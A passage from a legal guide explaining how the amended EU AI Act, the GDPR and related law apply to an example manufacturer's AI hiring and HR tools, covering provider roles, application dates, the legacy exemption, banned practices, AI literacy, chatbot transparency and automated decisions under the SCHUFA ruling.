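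It is harder to tell whether the Act covers hiring for remote work. A London company might use AI to rank applicants living in Spain for a job they would do from home. The ranking would affect applicants in the EU, but the company would read it and make every decision in London. The Act does not define where a company "uses" an output, so the company would be safer assuming that the Act applies.

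### From summarising applications to ranking them

A manager at the manufacturer has 60 applications for a maintenance job. The manager asks the general assistant to summarise each one under the same headings, then reads the applications and decides whom to invite. *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), by the law firm CMS, treats summarising CVs with Microsoft's assistant Copilot as ordinary use by a deployer, provided the recruiter assesses each candidate independently. The guide is not a neutral source on this point, because Microsoft promoted it. Schnurr finds the position less clear, particularly where staff use such an assistant to compare candidates systematically.

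Then the manager asks the assistant to rank all 60, which is a high-risk use. If the vendor has left its assistant open to use in hiring, the vendor would appear to be the provider under the Commission's draft approach. If the vendor has clearly excluded hiring, the manufacturer's role depends on whether one manager's request changed the assistant's intended purpose.

CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* also raises the question of whether a company becomes a provider when a single employee screens CVs with Copilot without authorisation. Management might not find out until a rejected applicant requests their data and learns how the company made its decision. The Act does not settle the question. A single unauthorised request looks more like misuse of the assistant than a company decision to give it a new purpose. Schnurr adds that a low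 threshold would turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. However, a low-ranked applicant is no better off because the company did not authorise the ranking.

The manufacturer's argument that it is not a provider gets weaker if the manager does this for every vacancy and HR knows about it. The manufacturer has almost no argument left if HR circulates a standard ranking prompt or builds an agent that scores and shortlists applicants. CMS accepts that such an agent may make the employer a provider.

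An AI agent with access to the company's files might also rank applicants without being asked, as one step in preparing for interviews. Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) a poor fit for such cases because the purpose emerges from the system's behaviour rather than from anyone's choice.

The manufacturer can avoid most of this because it already pays for a CV-ranking service whose vendor is the provider. It can tell managers to rank applicants only with that service, forbid them to score or compare applicants with the general assistant, and restrict what agents may do with application files. It also needs to check whether managers follow these rules. If HR knows managers ignore them, the manufacturer will struggle to describe the rankings as one employee's misuse.

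## Finding the date that applies to each tool

Once an employer knows a tool's class and its own role, it needs two dates. The first is the day the relevant rules start, which Article 113 of the AI Act sets. The second is the day the vendor first sold the tool in the EU. If that day is early enough, the legacy rule in Article 111(2) may exempt the tool from the high-risk duties.

### The calendar

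The table combines the amended Articles 111 and 113 with the timeline that the European Parliamentary Research Service updated in October 2026. The last column applies each date to the example manufacturer.

| Date | What starts | Effect on the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including AI literacy, and the original bans (Chapters I and II) | Covers all five tools |
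| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, supervision and penalties | No new duties as an employer |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, including transparency (Article 50) | Applicants must be able to know that the chatbot is a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | The general assistant's vendor must mark its output |
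| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) | Covers the CV-ranking service, the shift tool, the dashboard if it rates staff, and possibly the assistant, unless the legacy rule exempts them |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | None for HR software |
| 2 August 2030 | End of the legacy exemption for systems intended for public authorities | Probably none, but the wording leaves some doubt |

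By 2 September 2027, the Commission must publish guidance, with a template, on how providers should plan to monitor their systems after sale, according to the law firm Steptoe. That leaves providers three months to use it before the high-risk rules start.

### What the delay covers

Chapter III, on high-risk AI, has five sections. The legislators postponed three of them:

- **Section 1** (Articles 6 and 7) determines which systems are high-risk.
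- **Section 2** (Articles 8 to 15) sets the requirements for the systems themselves, such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.
- **Section 3** (Articles 16 to 27) sets the duties of providers, deployers, importers and distributors.

They made one exception. Article 6(5), which obliges the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, kept its original date.

Article 25, under which a customer can become a provider, is in Section 3. A manager who ranks applicants with the general assistant could therefore make the manufacturer a provider under that article only from 2 December 2027.

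Several rules on high-risk systems are outside the sections that the legislators postponed. Section 4, on the bodies that assess certain products, has applied since August 2025. Section 5, on conformity assessment and registration, keeps the general date of 2 August 2026. So do the later chapters, which include the right to an explanation and the provider's duty to report serious incidents.

### Do registration and the right to an explanation already apply?

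Article 49 requires vendors to register high-risk HR systems and tools that fall under the Article 6(3) exception. It also requires public authorities to register their own use of high-risk systems. Under Article 86, someone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer, here the employer, to explain the system's role in that decision. If both articles already apply, a rejected applicant could demand that explanation from the employer now.

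No published analysis of the amended law seems to argue directly that Articles 49 and 86 have applied since August 2026, but three general descriptions of the delay favour that view. Steptoe takes the view that the Omnibus did not change the start of any obligation it did not specifically address. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a note by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes the delay as covering only individual obligations and certain categories of system. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* refers to the postponement of "the bulk of" the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which implies that some were not postponed. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2026 as the start date for the right to an explanation, but the page predates the Omnibus.

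The drafting history also supports the earlier date. For AI in regulated products, the original Article 113 postponed Article 6(1) together with "the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", wherever in the Act they appeared. The Omnibus replaced that wording with a list of three sections, so a court could infer that the legislators wanted obligations outside those sections to start on time. Their main reason for the delay, the lack of technical standards, also has little to do with explaining a decision to an applicant.

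The European Commission, however, wrote in its draft guidelines that the Omnibus postponed Article 6(2) and "the corresponding obligations" together. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, likewise lists the obligations for Annex III systems under 2 December 2027 in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Neither source is strong evidence, because the Commission published its draft before the legislators adopted the final text and AKOS was summarising a calendar.

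The structure of the Act is a better argument for the later date. The right in Article 86 depends on the output of a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". Annex III describes the systems it lists as high-risk under Article 6(2), which does not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, no HR tool is legally high-risk. Under the earlier date, Section 5 would also, oddly, already require vendors to assess their products for conformity with requirements that do not yet bind them.

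The legacy rule supports the same conclusion. Every HR tool in use today was on the market before 2 December 2027. If these tools already count as high-risk, the legacy rule exempts their vendors and the employers who use them, at least until the tools' design changes significantly after that date. If they do not yet count as high-risk, Article 86 does not cover them. The only duty this argument does not cover is registering tools under the Article 6(3) exception, because the legacy rule protects only high-risk systems. But it would make little sense to require a vendor to register an exception from a classification that does not yet apply.

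An employer therefore probably does not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027. But it should not ignore a rejected applicant's request, because the GDPR already gives applicants related rights.

### The legacy rule

Article 111(2) exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the high-risk rules started from the Act, unless those systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" from that date on. For tools intended only for private companies, the exemption has no end date.

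Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, warns in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that a hiring system launched before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, calls the provision "a loophole". Caroli is right about the high-risk duties, but her phrase goes slightly too far, because Article 111(2) expressly keeps the bans in Article 5 in force for legacy systems.

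#### The first unit counts

Under recital 39 of the Omnibus, a tool's exemption depends on when the first unit of its "type and model" went on the EU market. Later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. For example, if a vendor sells a CV-ranking service to a Spanish retailer in June 2027 and a manufacturer subscribes to the identical service in 2029, the manufacturer's subscription is exempt too. An employer therefore needs the date of the vendor's first EU sale, because its own purchase date shows only that the first sale happened on or before that date.

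Recital 39 requires the first unit to have been on the market "lawfully". It does not specify which laws count, so it is unclear whether a tool that breached data protection law at launch could qualify.

#### The cut-off date

Article 111(2) sets the cut-off at "the date of application of Chapter III", which is careless drafting because the parts of Chapter III start on different dates. For HR tools, the sensible reading is 2 December 2027, when the rules that earlier tools would be exempt from start to apply. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reads it this way, and recital 39 supports this reading by referring to the date when "the relevant provisions" apply.

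Older guidance gives 2 August 2026. The European Commission used that date in its draft guidelines of May. In June, Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* concluded that tools launched between the two dates would get no protection. The legislators then amended Article 111(2), but in August the Commission's online FAQ still gave the old date. An employer buying a tool launched in early 2027 would get the wrong answer from any of these sources.

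#### What counts as a significant change

Recital 177 of the original AI Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, the same test that can turn an employer into a provider. This test works poorly for legacy tools because they have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. The only useful question left is whether the change alters the tool's purpose or affects matters that the high-risk requirements cover, such as accuracy, bias or human oversight.

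It is unclear whether a change of purpose alone ends the exemption. Recital 177 refers to significant changes in a system's "design or intended purpose", but Article 111(2) mentions only design. If the manufacturer started using its CV-ranking service to select staff for promotion, without altering the software, it could argue that the exemption still applied, because a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. That argument is risky, since the definition of a substantial modification includes a change of purpose.

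### What the legacy rule means for deployers

"Operators" in Article 111(2) include deployers, even though Recital 39 is mostly about providers. So if the CV-ranking service stays exempt, neither the vendor nor the manufacturer has the Act's high-risk duties for it.

Read literally, the article might even release employers from the AI literacy duty for legacy high-risk tools, because it preserves only the bans. Employers would then have fewer duties for a tool that ranks applicants than for a spam filter. The legislators are very unlikely to have wanted this, and employers should not rely on this reading.

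Employers also have little control over the exemption, because a vendor can end it for all its customers by redesigning the product. The Act gives deployers no extra time to adapt when that happens. Employers should therefore ask vendors to agree in the contract to give notice of design changes and to say whether they consider each change significant. Without such notice, an employer could take on new duties as soon as the product changes and find out only from the vendor's list of new features.

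### Cloud software that changes every few weeks

Recital 39 describes individual units of a fixed model, which fits lifts better than cloud software. A cloud vendor may run one version for all its customers and change it every few weeks. A new subscription is probably equivalent to another unit, but it is harder to tell when updates have turned the software into a different model.

A security patch or a new button layout should not count as a substantial modification. Retraining a ranking system on recent applications might, if it changes which groups of applicants reach the shortlist. Schnurr gives the example of a vendor that replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, significantly affecting the system's accuracy. Such an update may not count if it was anticipated in the conformity assessment or falls within the Act's special treatment of systems that continue to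 learn. Neither exception applies to a legacy tool that never had an assessment, so frequent updates threaten its exemption more than they threaten the status of a newer, assessed product.

Twenty minor releases in a year can also add up to a tool that ranks people quite differently, even if each is insignificant. Article 111(2) does not specify whether to compare each release with the one before it or with the version in use at the cut-off. Comparing with the cut-off version makes more sense, because otherwise a vendor could rebuild a product piece by piece and never lose the exemption. This requires a record of that version. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems* calls documenting the system's design the most important step before the cut-off, followed by careful control of later changes. The firm wrote this when the cut-off was still August 2026, but the advice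 applies equally to December 2027.

An update to one tool can affect another. Schnurr describes a hospital where a vendor recalibrates a system that scores patients' surgical risk, and a separate warning system that uses those scores becomes less reliable, although nobody has changed it. Similarly, if the manufacturer's shift tool took ratings from the performance dashboard, a new rating formula in the dashboard could change who gets which shifts without any change to the shift tool's design. Schnurr leaves open how the test should work for connected systems. If the two tools count as one AI system, the new formula could end the exemption for both.

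The general assistant is the least likely of the five tools to stay exempt for long. Developers of large language models release new versions often and retire old ones, so a vendor may be unable to keep the product unchanged.

### Four dated cases

**A manufacturer bought a CV ranker in 2025, and its design has never changed significantly.** The purchase shows that the tool was on the EU market well before the cut-off, so neither the vendor nor the manufacturer acquires high-risk duties for it on 2 December 2027. The manufacturer can add users in 2028 without losing the exemption, and the vendor may fix faults as long as the design does not change significantly.

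**Replacing the same CV ranker's underlying model in March 2028** would probably end the exemption, because a different model can change the tool's accuracy and its treatment of different groups, both central to the high-risk requirements. The vendor would have to complete a conformity assessment before releasing the new version, and the manufacturer would have a deployer's duties as soon as it used that version. The vendor might argue that the change is insignificant because the new model ranks applicants almost identically, but it would need test results to show this. If the vendor had replaced the model in November 2027, the exemption would have survived, because only changes from 2 December 2027 onwards count.

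If a tool is first placed on the EU market in January 2028, the legacy rule does not apply. The vendor must comply before the first EU sale, and the manufacturer must comply from the first day it uses the tool. Earlier sales in the United States do not change this, because recital 39 refers to the EU market. A single genuine sale in Portugal in November 2027 would have exempted the tool. An advertisement or demonstration would not have been enough, because placing a system on the market means supplying it for distribution or use.

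**A city council's legacy tool.** Suppose an Irish council has used the same CV ranker since 2025, without significant changes. Like the manufacturer, the council is exempt in December 2027, but its tool must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. If the vendor replaces the model in March 2028, the council probably loses the exemption then. Tech Policy Press and the Commission's online answers wrongly give the council's final deadline as 31 December 2030. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), a chart by the Future of Privacy Forum, shows that this date applies to parts of certain large EU databases.

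The council's deadline could also affect the manufacturer. Article 111(2) sets the 2030 date for providers and deployers of systems "intended to be used by public authorities", and many vendors sell the same HR software to councils and companies. Read literally, the phrase covers every deployer of such a product, including private employers. The legislators probably meant only public-sector use, but they did not write that limit into the article. The manufacturer should ask its vendor whether it markets the CV ranker to public bodies. If it does, the vendor will have to make the product compliant by August 2030 or stop offering it to those bodies, and the manufacturer cannot be sure its own exemption will last beyond that date.

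## AI Act duties that employers must meet now

The delay and the legacy rule concern the AI Act's high-risk duties. Employers must already avoid the practices that Article 5 bans, support their staff's AI literacy under Article 4, and follow the transparency rules in Article 50. None of these duties depends on whether a tool is high-risk, so the manufacturer has to check all five of its tools, including the booking chatbot.

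### Emotion recognition

Article 5(1)(f) bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to vendors that sell a system for this purpose and to employers that use one. Employers cannot avoid the ban by getting staff consent, because the article makes no exception for it.

In its 2025 guidelines on the banned practices, the Commission counts recruitment and probation as part of the workplace. Using an interview tool that rates applicants' enthusiasm or nervousness from their faces or voices therefore breaks the ban, even if recruiters ignore the rating. A call centre may use voice analysis to track whether callers sound angry, for instance to help staff with difficult conversations, but may not use it to track anger in its own staff. Since both voices are on the same call, an employer that buys such a product should get the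 vendor to confirm in writing that it analyses only the caller.

The Commission also accepts emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, if HR never sees the results and they cannot affect the person's assessment or promotion. Employers should be cautious about relying on this, because the article lists exceptions only for medical and safety reasons, and a court might not accept training as another exception.

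The Commission reads the exception narrowly. Medical reasons mean treatment, and safety reasons mean protecting life and health, not property. Tools for general stress monitoring at work or for detecting signs of burnout or depression do not qualify, even if a vendor sells them as wellbeing products.

Some similar tools fall outside the ban. Pain and fatigue are physical states, not emotions, so the manufacturer could install a camera that warns drowsy forklift drivers. The ban also doesn't cover software that detects a smile, unless the software infers from it that the person is happy.

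The Commission interprets the ban on emotion recognition at work as applying only when emotions are inferred from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. Under this interpretation, the ban does not cover software that infers mood from the words people write. The Commission bases this limit on the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system and on recital 44. But Article 5(1)(f), which contains the ban, does not mention biometric data, so a tool that scores morale from staff chat messages still carries some legal risk. Such a tool would probably also be high-risk under the Act, because it monitors workers' behaviour.

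Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required employers that lawfully use emotion recognition to tell people about it. Giving notice does not make a banned system lawful. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice must reach everyone exposed to the system, including people it analyses only later, from recordings. Under this article, the employer must disclose that the system is operating but does not have to say why. The call centre in the example above would have to inform its callers.

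### Biometric categorisation, social scoring and manipulation

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. An interview tool that inferred applicants' religion from their faces would break this ban. The ban does not cover age or gender, but under Article 50(3) an employer that uses a system to estimate them from biometric data generally has to inform the people concerned.

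The ban does not stop a company from labelling biometric data it acquired lawfully. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission gives the example of labelling data so that a recruitment system does not disadvantage an ethnic group. A vendor that tests a video tool for bias therefore does not breach the ban just by sorting the test recordings by ethnic group, although data protection law limits how it may do so.

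The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) applies to private companies as well as governments. It covers systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

The manufacturer's performance dashboard uses data about work for decisions about work, so scoring people does not by itself make it social scoring. It would be social scoring if the company bought data on applicants' unpaid bills or private social media posts, scored them on it, and rejected those with low scores. An authority might consider the shift tool's penalty disproportionate if two late arrivals lowered a worker's reliability score so far that the tool cut the person's hours for months.

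Article 5(1)(a) bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that distorts behaviour with the same effect by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. These thresholds are high, and a scheduling app that asks staff to volunteer for a Saturday shift clearly does not meet them. An app might meet them if it picked out workers in debt and falsely told them they would lose their jobs for refusing night shifts, and they then worked dangerously long hours.

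Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI that generates intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Under recital 12 of the Omnibus, the ban on use applies only to deployers that use a system for that purpose, so a company does not breach it by accident. An employee could still misuse the manufacturer's general assistant to make such an image of a colleague, so the company's rules on AI should explicitly forbid this.

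None of the manufacturer's five tools, as described so far, breaks a ban. But an update could add an "engagement" score to a video tool or a "mood" panel to a dashboard, so the person who keeps the inventory should check the vendor's release notes for such features and have them switched off.

### The AI literacy duty before and after the Omnibus

AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI systems in an informed way and recognise their risks. From 2 February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since 27 July 2026, they have instead had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". The European Union also clarified that companies need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual.

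Law-firm notes from before the end of July often describe only the old duty, whose standard is out of date. Notes from the previous winter can wrongly suggest that companies have no literacy duty, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping it and having the Commission and member states encourage AI literacy instead. Parliament and the Council kept the duty on companies and also required the Commission and member states to support them.

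The change of verb makes less practical difference than it suggests. The old duty already required companies to act only to their "best extent", so an employer did not automatically break the law when an employee misunderstood a tool. The new version removes the undefined target of a "sufficient level", but an employer that does nothing is still in breach.

Companies must still take account of what their staff already know, the context in which they use the AI, and the people on whom they use it. A twenty-minute video on "what is AI" sent to all 2,000 of the manufacturer's employees would hardly meet the needs of a recruiter who works with ranked applications every day.

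The duty covers staff and "other persons" who deal with AI systems on the company's behalf. For the manufacturer, these other persons include an agency recruiter who uses its applicant system and a contractor who maintains the dashboard. They do not include the applicants the CV-ranking service assesses or the workers whose shifts the tool plans.

### A proportionate literacy programme

Under the new Article 4(2), the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. Since 2025 it has kept a public collection of companies' training practices, but it warns that copying one does not create a presumption of compliance. In 2025 it also answered common questions about the duty, recommending that companies work out which AI systems they use, in what role and with what risks, and then fit the training to the people concerned. Just asking staff to read a tool's instructions might not be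 enough. For example, staff who use ChatGPT to write advertising copy or translate text should know that it can invent things.

The Commission wrote these answers for the old, stricter duty, so an employer that follows them now should be safe. Applied to the manufacturer, they might lead to a programme like this:

| Group | What they should be able to do | Suitable training |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | Explain what the CV ranking takes into account and what it misses; decide when to read low-ranked applications; recognise a banned feature, such as a score for enthusiasm | A half-day session in which they rank applications from an old vacancy themselves and compare the result with the tool's |
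| Line managers | Know which uses of the general assistant the company forbids; check a summary against the application; question a rating or shift plan that does not fit what they know of the person | A one-hour session and a page of rules with examples |
| HR analysts | Interpret the vendor's accuracy figures; notice when results differ between groups or change after an update; know which changes to settings need legal advice | Training on each tool, with the vendor present, repeated after major updates |

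The line managers' session is short, but it may prevent the most trouble, because line managers are the largest of the three groups and the general assistant is the easiest tool for staff to misuse. Managers who know that the company forbids using it to rank applicants, and why, are less likely to try.

Companies do not need a certificate or an AI officer to comply, and in its answers the Commission accepts an internal record of training as evidence. A useful record would show who took part and when, which tools the session covered, what material the trainer used, and why the company chose that content for that group. The reason for that choice shows that the company considered the context, as Article 4 requires. The manufacturer should also record how it trains new staff and what it does when a tool changes.

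Test scores are optional, but a company can use a short exercise to check whether the training worked. This matters because in 2027 the people who oversee high-risk tools will need to be competent, and a training record alone will not be enough.

### What Article 50 requires of chatbot vendors

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission approved its guidelines on the article only thirteen days earlier. The cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (European Commission, 2026), said that formal adoption would follow once translations were ready. The guidelines' web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), now describes them as adopted and offers most of the translations. Like the Commission's other guidelines, they are not binding.

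In its online answers, the European Commission assigns the first two of the article's four duties to providers and the other two to deployers. Article 50(1), the duty most relevant to recruitment, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also presents this as an obligation of providers. The vendor of the manufacturer's chatbot must therefore build in the notice.

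A system falls under Article 50(1) if it is an AI system, is meant for a two-way exchange, communicates directly, and deals with humans rather than machines. The booking chatbot meets all four conditions, and so does an AI interviewer that listens to an answer and asks a follow-up question. A tool that only records answers to fixed questions for software to score later probably doesn't meet them all, because it never responds to what the applicant says.

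The notice must appear by the start of the first interaction. The European Commission accepts a plain sentence such as "You are interacting with an AI system" in a chat window, or a spoken equivalent at the start of a call. It rejects a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions, a vague word like "assistant", and a general statement that services on a website use AI. A chatbot must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks.

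One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as long exchanges in sensitive contexts. Job interviews are not among its examples, but a forty-minute conversation that may decide whether someone gets a job seems similar enough for a vendor to include a reminder.

The vendor can omit the notice if it is obvious that the system is AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt", and excludes systems open to the general public where vulnerable people may not realise they are dealing with AI. Anyone can use a chatbot on a careers page, including older and disabled applicants, so its vendor should not rely on the exception.

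An assistant for the manufacturer's own HR staff could qualify for the exception. The Commission gives the example of an internal assistant for "properly trained staff" who know they are using AI. So if the manufacturer built such an assistant itself, literacy training would also help it rely on the exception.

Existing chatbots had no transition period for this notice. The Commission expects every system covered by Article 50(1) to comply from 2 August 2026, regardless of when the vendor first sold it. An AI interviewer launched in 2024 may be exempt from the high-risk duties under the legacy rule, but in the Commission's view it must still disclose that it is an AI.

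Under Article 50(2), providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The transition period for older systems has ended. The Commission says this duty covers summaries, so the vendor of the general assistant must mark its summaries of applications. Grammar corrections, translations and very short outputs such as numbers are exempt. A CV-ranking tool's score therefore needs no mark, although it may matter far more to the applicant than a summary does.

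### When the employer has duties under Article 50

An employer that builds its own chatbot is the provider and must supply the notice itself. The European Commission also treats a company as a provider if it modifies a generative system, for instance with new training data, and then puts it into service under its own name. If an employer connects a vendor's product to its careers page without modifying it, the vendor keeps the provider's duties.

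As a deployer, the manufacturer has no duty under Article 50(1), but it can make the vendor's notice ineffective by hiding the opening message, or by renaming the chatbot "Anna" and adding a photograph of a woman. Article 50 does not specify who is responsible in that case. The vendor could say that it supplied a compliant product, and an authority could treat the altered chatbot as the manufacturer's own system. The manufacturer should leave the notice in place, check that it appears in both German and English, and keep dated screenshots.

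Under Article 50(4), employers that deploy AI to create deepfakes must also label them visibly or audibly. Deepfakes are AI-generated images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. One of the Commission's examples is a video in which a realistic synthetic version of the chief executive congratulates employees on the year's results. The vendor's machine-readable mark is not enough, because viewers cannot see it.

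The Commission counts realistic AI-generated people who do not exist as deepfakes, so an AI interviewer with a lifelike human face might need a label from the employer as well as the vendor's notice. A clear on-screen notice from the start could probably serve as both, but the employer should check the notice rather than assume the vendor has dealt with it.

If the manufacturer commissions a recruitment film from an advertising agency and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI, the agency is the deployer and must add any required label. AI-written job advertisements are unlikely to need a label, because the labelling duty for text covers only publications meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety.

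The table applies these rules to common situations in HR.

| Situation | Notice required by Article 50 | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot books interviews | That the applicant is dealing with AI | Vendor |
| An AI interviewer asks questions and responds to the answers | The same, and possibly a label if it has a lifelike face | Vendor for the notice, employer for the label |
| An AI agent emails applicants by itself | That it is AI, and for whom it is acting | Vendor |
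| A recruiter reviews and sends an email that AI drafted | None | |
| Software scores recorded interview answers later | Probably none, unless it categorises people by biometric data | Employer, if it does |
| The CV-ranking service puts applications in order | None | |
| A company video shows a synthetic chief executive | A visible or audible label | Employer |

### Does Article 50 require employers to disclose AI evaluation?

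Article 50 does not require employers to tell candidates when AI has helped to evaluate them, although this is a common claim. Its four duties concern contact with an AI system, the marking of generated content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and the labelling of deepfakes and certain published texts. A CV-ranking service that works in the background involves none of these. The European Commission expressly excludes "backend decision-support systems" from Article 50(1) where the user sees only the output and cannot interact with the system.

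The duty people have in mind is in Article 26(11), which requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to tell people when those systems make, or help to make, decisions about them. Legislators postponed this duty to December 2027. In a footnote to its July guidelines, the Commission explains that the two articles require different information, although a company can combine both in one notice. Both duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, so an adviser who confused them would still have given employers the right date.

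One passage in the guidelines does support the claim. The Commission considers a chatbot notice insufficient if it only names the technology and does not explain "the function or implications of the system for the user". An applicant could argue that the most important implication of an AI interviewer is that it scores the answers. However, where the Commission sets out what a notice must contain, it requires only disclosure of the "artificial, non-human nature" of the other party. The argument would also work only against the vendor of a system that applicants talk to, so it would not help someone whose CV a ranking service placed 300th out of 400.

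The manufacturer's applicants must therefore be able to know that the chatbot arranging their interview is an AI system, but until December 2027 the AI Act does not entitle them to know that other AI software helped decide whether they got an interview. Data protection law may already require the manufacturer to tell them this. The chatbot's opening message can cover both points by explaining that the applicant is talking to an AI system that only books interviews, and that recruiters use separate AI software to rank applications.

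## Other laws that already govern AI in hiring and management

Until December 2027, a rejected applicant challenging the manufacturer's CV ranking will have to rely mainly on data protection and equality law. Employees can use the same laws. Their representatives also have rights to information and consultation that can delay a new tool or, in Germany, block it. These laws apply whether or not a tool is high-risk under the AI Act, and the legacy rule gives no exemption from them.

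### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this right as a prohibition in principle, so an employer can break the rule even if no applicant complains.

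The GDPR allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. An employer that relies on contractual necessity or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR further limits decisions that use sensitive data, which many CVs contain, for example when an applicant mentions an illness or a trade union post.

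These exceptions are hard to use in hiring. Consent must be freely given, and applicants have little choice if they expect to be rejected for refusing. As for necessity, the EU's data protection authorities accepted in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that a company with tens of thousands of applications might need software to produce a shortlist. The manufacturer, with 400 applications for a vacancy, would have more trouble showing that people could not do the shortlisting.

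A company also cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every result without looking at it. Under the same guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had breached Article 22 when it blocked drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, because the human role in those decisions was little more than symbolic.

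### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

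The CJEU read Article 22(1) as setting three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The judges held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling, which met the second condition. On the third, the German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

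The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not do so because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

### Applying SCHUFA to a CV ranker

If the manufacturer's recruiters read only the top 30 of 400 applications, Article 22 probably applies to the other 370 even without the SCHUFA ruling, because no human considers them. SCHUFA matters more when recruiters open every application but nearly always follow the ranking. The ruling depended on evidence of how lenders behaved, so an employer should know how its own recruiters behave. If they invited someone from outside the top 30 for only two of the last fifty vacancies, the company would struggle to show that they judge applications independently. The process probably falls outside Article 22 if recruiters assess every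 application before looking at its score.

SCHUFA concerned a separate agency with its own responsibility for the data, whereas the vendor of a CV ranker usually processes applications on the employer's behalf. The employer would then be responsible for both the ranking and the rejection, so the gap in protection that worried the judges would be smaller. The manufacturer might rely on this difference, but it is unlikely to succeed, because the CJEU based its conclusion on the wording of Article 22 and the determining role of the score, and used the gap only to confirm it.

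A vendor that scores people in its own candidate database and sells the scores to employers is much closer to SCHUFA's position. The privacy lawyer Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the company that produces the score must then comply with Article 22, as well as the one that uses it.

Reading the remaining 370 applications at five minutes each would take about 31 hours, which is the work the company bought the service to avoid. To avoid it, the company needs an exception. It would have to record why it considers automated shortlisting necessary for that vacancy, tell applicants that it uses automated shortlisting, and offer rejected applicants a review by someone who can put them back on the shortlist. A court might still disagree that automated shortlisting was necessary.

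### Notices and access requests

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, an employer must tell applicants what it does with their data and why. If it makes decisions covered by Article 22, it must also disclose this and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. The articles do not expressly require that explanation when a ranking only supports a human decision, but under recital 60, companies should still tell people about profiling. The manufacturer should therefore mention the CV ranking in its privacy notice in either case, without waiting for the AI Act's notice duty to apply.

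Article 15 of the GDPR gives applicants and employees a right of access to their data, normally within one month. This includes scores, ranks and written assessments. It can also include a saved summary that a manager produced with the general assistant, so the company needs to know where these are kept. For decisions under Article 22, applicants and employees can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind them.

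The CJEU explained what this means in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, usually called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports that a customer could not get a mobile phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check produced a negative result. An Austrian court had already decided that the company had failed to explain the result properly, and another court needed to know what a proper explanation would contain.

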